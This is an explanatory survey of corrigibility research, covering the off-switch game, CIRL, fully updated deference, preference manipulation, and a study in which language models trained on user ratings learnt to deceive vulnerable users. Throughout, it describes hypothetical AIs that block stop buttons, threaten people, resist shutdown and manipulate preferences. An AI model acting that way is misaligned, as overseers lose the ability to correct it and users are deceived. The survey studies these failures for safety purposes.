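The people in the planning world don't have a working terminal, which creates a more surprising problem. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, such people end up attacking the agent because they can't correct it. The agent may then prepare for an attack that real people have no reason to launch, since they can use the terminal.

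Making an agent plan as if its stop button had no effect can fail in a similar way. The agent might plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that threats work better when nobody can reach the button. It therefore still has an indirect reason to block access to the button.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues compare several of these designs using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

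As in the proof for MONA, an agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path from a decision to a diamond. If every path from that thing to a diamond passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may depend on another.

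The table classifies five designs by how the agent's reward function, or the user's feedback about it, can affect what the agent maximises.

| Design | Path to what the agent maximises | Possible reason to influence the reward function or feedback | Response to a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Direct | To receive more reward | Steers it if it can |
| Uses its present reward function and foresees changes | Through later decisions made with other reward functions | To preserve the reward function | Avoids it |
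| Uses its present reward function and ignores changes | None | None | Follows it but doesn't seek it |
| Learns what the user wants, as in CIRL | Through its own later decisions | To make the feedback more informative | Learns from it if it seems informative |
| Uses the reward function a default policy would have led to | Through its own later decisions | To learn more about the counterfactual | May ignore it if the default policy wouldn't have prompted it |

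These results depend on assumptions that designers could easily miss. One is that the reward function or feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions. For example, if other agents can read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Holtman's agent with the terminal belongs in the third row. Such agents accept corrections, but their behaviour can be wasteful. On the grid, an agent might push rocks into the goal area, then have to remove them to make room for diamonds after the user corrects it. An agent that learns what the user wants, or what the user would have said, can plan for several possible reward functions at once, which may make it more careful about side effects.

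Everitt and colleagues propose combining the two. The agent learns its reward function through an uninfluenceable process, but plans as if nobody will ever change that process. It will ask the user where to deliver the item because the answer is useful. If the learning process starts causing problems, the user can replace it with one that returns whatever reward function is currently installed, and the agent has no reason to resist. But the agent also has no reason to tell the user that the process needs replacing, so the user has to notice the problem without the agent's help.

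## Wrong human models and preferences that can be changed

A robot with a fixed, indirectly defined goal accepts correction as long as its human model correctly describes how a person's words and actions depend on what the person wants, and the robot's own actions do not change what the person wants. Both assumptions are doubtful for real people. Their mistakes can look just like unusual tastes, and their tastes change, sometimes because of the machines they use.

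### Behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Someone who orders a third drink may want it, or may be failing to keep a resolution to go home. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, describes this ambiguity using a planner p, which turns a reward function R into a policy. The planner covers everything rational and irrational about how a person pursues what they want. A pair (p, R) fits a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π.

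The paper assumes that the robot already knows the person's policy perfectly, so further observation can't help. Very different pairs still fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They want exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They hate everything they do |
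| Acts the same way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | They want nothing |
| The person's real planner, but with every reward reversed | The reverse of the person's real reward function | They have the opposite values and pursue them backwards |

Every reward function fits the observed policy, because some planner maps that reward function to the policy. Whatever the robot then does, it incurs at least half the maximum possible loss under some reward function.

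When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The fourth is the true pair with little more than two minus signs added. An accurate account of someone's values and biases has to separate the two, so Mindermann and Armstrong expect it to be longer than the first three pairs. A robot that prefers simple explanations therefore has no reason to choose the true one.

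This argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but they would have to know the true pair first.

The robot needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, assumptions about values or rationality that it can't get from observation. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a pattern of brain activity that predicts what a person will do. The pattern might be the anticipation of ice cream, or it might trigger a tic that the person dislikes and can't stop. A robot could learn what the pattern causes, but it would need a normative assumption to tell whether the person values the result.

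### Good predictions from a wrong model

IRL already works well on many narrow problems, where designers can choose reasonable assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans describe a case where an assumption is slightly wrong. A person has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Doing the task lowers the person's utility by 1, and finishing it brings a reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all.

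One of the two human models compared assumed that the person was rational apart from random mistakes. After the person had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to the person than the effort it took. When the person finally did the work, this model explained the whole sequence as random mistakes, and its estimate returned to roughly where it began. The other model allowed for people who give too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

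Testing a human model's predictions may not show that it is wrong about what the person values. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong predicts only 98 correctly. Designers who choose by accuracy will pick the first model, which has the person's values wrong.

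### A distorted answer that the robot thinks it can decode

The delivery robot gained nothing by forcing its user to say "home", because the forced answer was uninformative. But some manipulation distorts an answer without destroying the information in it. *Human Control* gives an example in which a person is equally likely to want option 0, 1 or 2. If the robot manipulates the person, they report the next number up, or 0 if they want 2. A robot that knows this can reverse the shift and recover the true preference.

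In this example, the robot gets extra reward for manipulating the person, so manipulating them and decoding their answer scores more than asking honestly. However, another person might respond to the same manipulation by reporting the next number down. A robot that expects the first kind of person and meets the second will choose the wrong option every time.

| What the robot does | Person who shifts up | Person who shifts down |
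|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly and obeys | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Manipulates, then subtracts one | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Manipulates, then adds one | −2/3 | More than 2/3 |

A robot that decodes the answer wrongly scores below 0, which is what it would get by switching itself off. Asking honestly works with both people, and the robot doesn't have to know which one it is dealing with.

How sure the robot must be before it manipulates the person depends on how much it gains. If successful manipulation adds 0.1, the robot will manipulate only if it is more than about 93% sure of its decoding rule. The robot's doubt about its human model therefore gives the person some protection, but the person loses it if the robot is confident in a wrong model.

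An agent can take control away from people even when it correctly decodes what they want. The same paper describes a chatbot whose users may or may not want to continue a conversation. The chatbot could talk each user into requesting the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they request, and so stop exactly when it should. But if a user came to care only about whether the chatbot obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would score −1, while an honest, obedient one would still serve the user well. *Human Control* proves that an agent remains safe under such changes of mind only if it obeys requests to shut down and makes sure that people request shutdown when they need to. The proof covers changes that don't make people less watchful.

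### Manipulation as a move in the game

In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong adds manipulation to CIRL. The robot makes its first move before anything is at stake, and one option is to manipulate the human, for example with drugs, propaganda or brain surgery. If it does, the human pursues reward function A from then on. Otherwise, the human pursues B. The robot doesn't know either function at the start, but it can predict that the human's behaviour will depend on its first move.

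CIRL has no reward function that describes this human, because rewards in the game depend only on the current state and actions and so can't depend on what the robot did to the human several steps earlier. The robot could conclude that a drugged human is irrational and really values B. Most people would agree, but the robot can't learn this from behaviour, for the reasons Mindermann and Armstrong give. Designers could label the manipulative actions, but Armstrong points out that a robot able to recognise every manipulative action wouldn't have the problem. If designers instead let rewards depend on the whole history, they get the circumstance-dependent preferences of the heroin example.

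A commenter attributes the problem to CIRL's assumption that both players see the full state of the world. A drug changes something inside the human that the robot can't see, so the game would need a hidden human state that the robot could change. Another comment accepts Armstrong's criticism but treats such failings as fairly minor, because nobody can expect an AI to work out what confused people want when they can't work it out themselves. That defence is reasonable when people were already confused, but here the robot causes the confusion.

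### The off-switch game

If a robot has the wrong human model, people may still be able to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether the robot would let them. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, propose the plan and let the human switch it off, or switch itself off. It wants what is best for the human but doesn't know whether the plan is good.

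Suppose the plan is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, switching off is worth 0, and the robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the plan is good. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A human who always decides correctly would allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so proposing the plan has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn from the human's decision whether the plan is good, and the value of that information is 7 − 4 = 3.

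Suppose the human decides wrongly with probability e, and let p be the probability the robot assigns to the plan being good. Proposing the plan is worth 10(p − e), and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). Proposing is better whenever e is less than 1 − p, so the robot defers as long as it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

| Credence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of proposing it to a human who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
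|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the last row in general terms: a robot that is certain of the plan's value has an incentive to defer only if the human is rational. The paper adds that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so readily that it isn't much use. Deferring also isn't always best for the human. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger hasn't been watching the road and may make a worse decision than the car would by following its best guess.

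Deference also depends on the robot still having something to learn. *The Off-Switch Game* points out that an agent that can't learn any more about its reward function acts as if the average of the remaining candidates were the true one, even if it is still uncertain.

In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell describes a later study with Smitha Milli that repeats the game over many rounds. In each round, the human sees ten possible actions and tells the robot which one to take, but the robot may do something else. Over time, the robot becomes less uncertain about what the human wants. A robot that weighed each instruction against its own beliefs did better than one that always obeyed, as long as it knew which features of the actions could matter to the human. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, because the robot learnt to ignore them. But if relevant features were missing, the robot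 could become confidently wrong, and if enough were missing, it might disobey in the first round.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the robot's reason to defer. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ and recommends an action. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

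The faulty robot can learn θ from the human's advice, but it takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because its own formula makes that action worth 2 or 54, both more than the safe action. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average. Even if the other 95% go perfectly, they contribute only 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so the human would be better off without the robot.

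Letting the human order a shutdown partway through doesn't change this, because the faulty robot still expects more reward from continuing. The theorem behind the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's rewards are correct, and here they aren't.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Forced obedience.** The robot has to obey a shutdown order. The human recommends the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does anything else, so the game is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the human is able to stop it, the faulty robot does so, and the game has a negative value again.
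- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now shuts down when told to, but so does a working one, and the human gets nothing.
- **Compensation for shutting down.** The result depends on a trivial detail. If avoiding the button carries a small penalty, the robot lets the human stop it. If the robot can gain a little by using the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button.

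Another safeguard is to have the robot follow orders for a trial period and then act independently only if it has predicted the orders well. Carey gives an example where this fails too. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Its predictions look perfect during the trial, but afterwards it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, nobody can shut the robot down once the trial ends.

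Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the program has serious errors. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module. Carey thinks someone could describe such a system within CIRL, but the paper doesn't provide a design.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection to relying on uncertainty, known as the problem of fully updated deference, applies even without a programming error. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that wants to satisfy human preferences. The AI has three equally likely theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer runs to switch it off.

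The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two equally likely theories. If it guesses between them, it expects a score of 0.5. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want. Suppose the AI expects this to score 0.6 by whichever theory is true. Being switched off is then better than guessing. But the AI can instead resist, find out which theory is right, and act on it, for a score close to 1.

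The delivery robot went to the restaurant because it expected to choose better once it knew more. This AI protects itself for the same reason. It can do so before it finishes learning, because it can foresee that being switched off would prevent it from using what it will learn later.

If people want either paperclips or staples, as the AI assumes, they eventually get what they want. But if they want neither, further learning only makes the AI more confident in a wrong answer, and it has no reason to let anyone intervene.

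The post quotes several replies from Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. He argues that the AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better theory a probability of zero, so they should start with a broad range of theories. If that range left out people's exact preferences but included a close match, people might still get 99.9% of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve on their own. Russell also points out that "keep observing" is itself a plan. Unless the AI is sure that observing is harmless, it can't be sure that people would allow it, so it still has a reason to let them decide.

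Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the average of the remaining theories. He believes that with any learning rule people currently know how to write, this average would be disastrously far from human values. Nobody would need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, but an AI whose rule was missing one line wouldn't let anyone add it.

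The post concludes that the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that it can't correct. Carey's game and the experiments with missing features show that this can happen. Bayesian updating can raise the probability of a theory that started too low, but it can't add a theory that the designers left out. Carey's sign error also makes Russell's 99.9% less reassuring, because a one-character mistake in the program turned a gain of 1 into a loss of 50. None of this shows how often real systems would make such mistakes.

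### Preferences that the robot can change

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that how realistic this is depends on what θ represents. If θ represents what would be good for the person overall, it may well stay fixed, but its connection to behaviour could be extremely complicated and the person may not know θ. If θ represents how the person feels from day today, their behaviour is easier to interpret, but θ clearly changes.

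People also discover preferences by trying things. Hadfield-Menell describes a visitor who has never had tea or coffee. A robot that treats the visitor's first choice as a settled preference will keep making the wrong drink. A better robot lets the visitor try both before inferring which one they prefer. This influences what the visitor learns about their tastes without changing those tastes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study cases where the tastes themselves change. They extend the Markov decision process so that the person's reward parameter can change at every step along with the state of the world:

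T(s′, θ′|s, θ, a)

The transition function gives the probability that the next state will be s′ and the person's next preferences will be θ′, given the present state s, the present preferences θ and the AI's action a. Each θ has its own reward function, so "what the person wants" is ambiguous, and designers have to decide whether the person's present or later judgement counts.

An example shows how much depends on that decision. A news app shows its user one item a day for ten days. At first, the user values each serious article at 1 and each gossip item at 0. If the app shows gossip on the first day, the user values each gossip item at 2 and each serious article at 0 from the second day on.

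| What the app maximises | Ten serious articles | Ten days of gossip | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value by the user's preferences on each day | 10 | 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 | Gossip |
| Value by the user's final preferences | 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 | Gossip |
| Value by the user's initial preferences | 10 | 0 | Serious articles |

The first two objectives reward the app for changing the user, but the third doesn't. It resembles the delivery robot's goal, which is what the user wanted before the robot acted. But it also prevents changes that people later welcome. If a child dislikes reading, a tutor that judged everything by the child's initial preferences would never teach the child to enjoy it.

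Considering only the present day helps here because the app would choose the article, worth 1, over the gossip, worth 0. It wouldn't help if the first piece of gossip were worth slightly more than the article. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that a short planning horizon is only a partial remedy. They compare eight possible objectives and conclude that each either encourages influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious.

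For Bayesian value learners, preferences that can be changed are a different problem from a wrong human model. A robot could predict perfectly how its actions would change someone and still need its designers to specify which of that person's preferences to serve.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. This setup has few of the safeguards in CIRL. They tested several everyday settings, including therapy-like conversations and help with bookings, and the models reliably learnt to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings.

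The models learnt to manipulate vulnerable users even when these made up only 2% of all users. They recognised these users and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check of average behaviour could easily miss the problem. A small share of vulnerable users is enough because a model that can tell users apart can manipulate the vulnerable ones without doing worse with the others. The researchers also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

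A milder form of the problem has appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. The company later said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited this behaviour.

These systems resemble Armstrong's robot whose goal is whatever the user says, so the experiments support his concern about training directly on feedback. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers chose how many of them were vulnerable.

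They don't test a Bayesian value learner, which would discount a rating it had obtained by deception if its human model accounted for the deception. To build one, designers would need a model of how people respond to flattery, pressure and lies, which they couldn't infer from behaviour alone.
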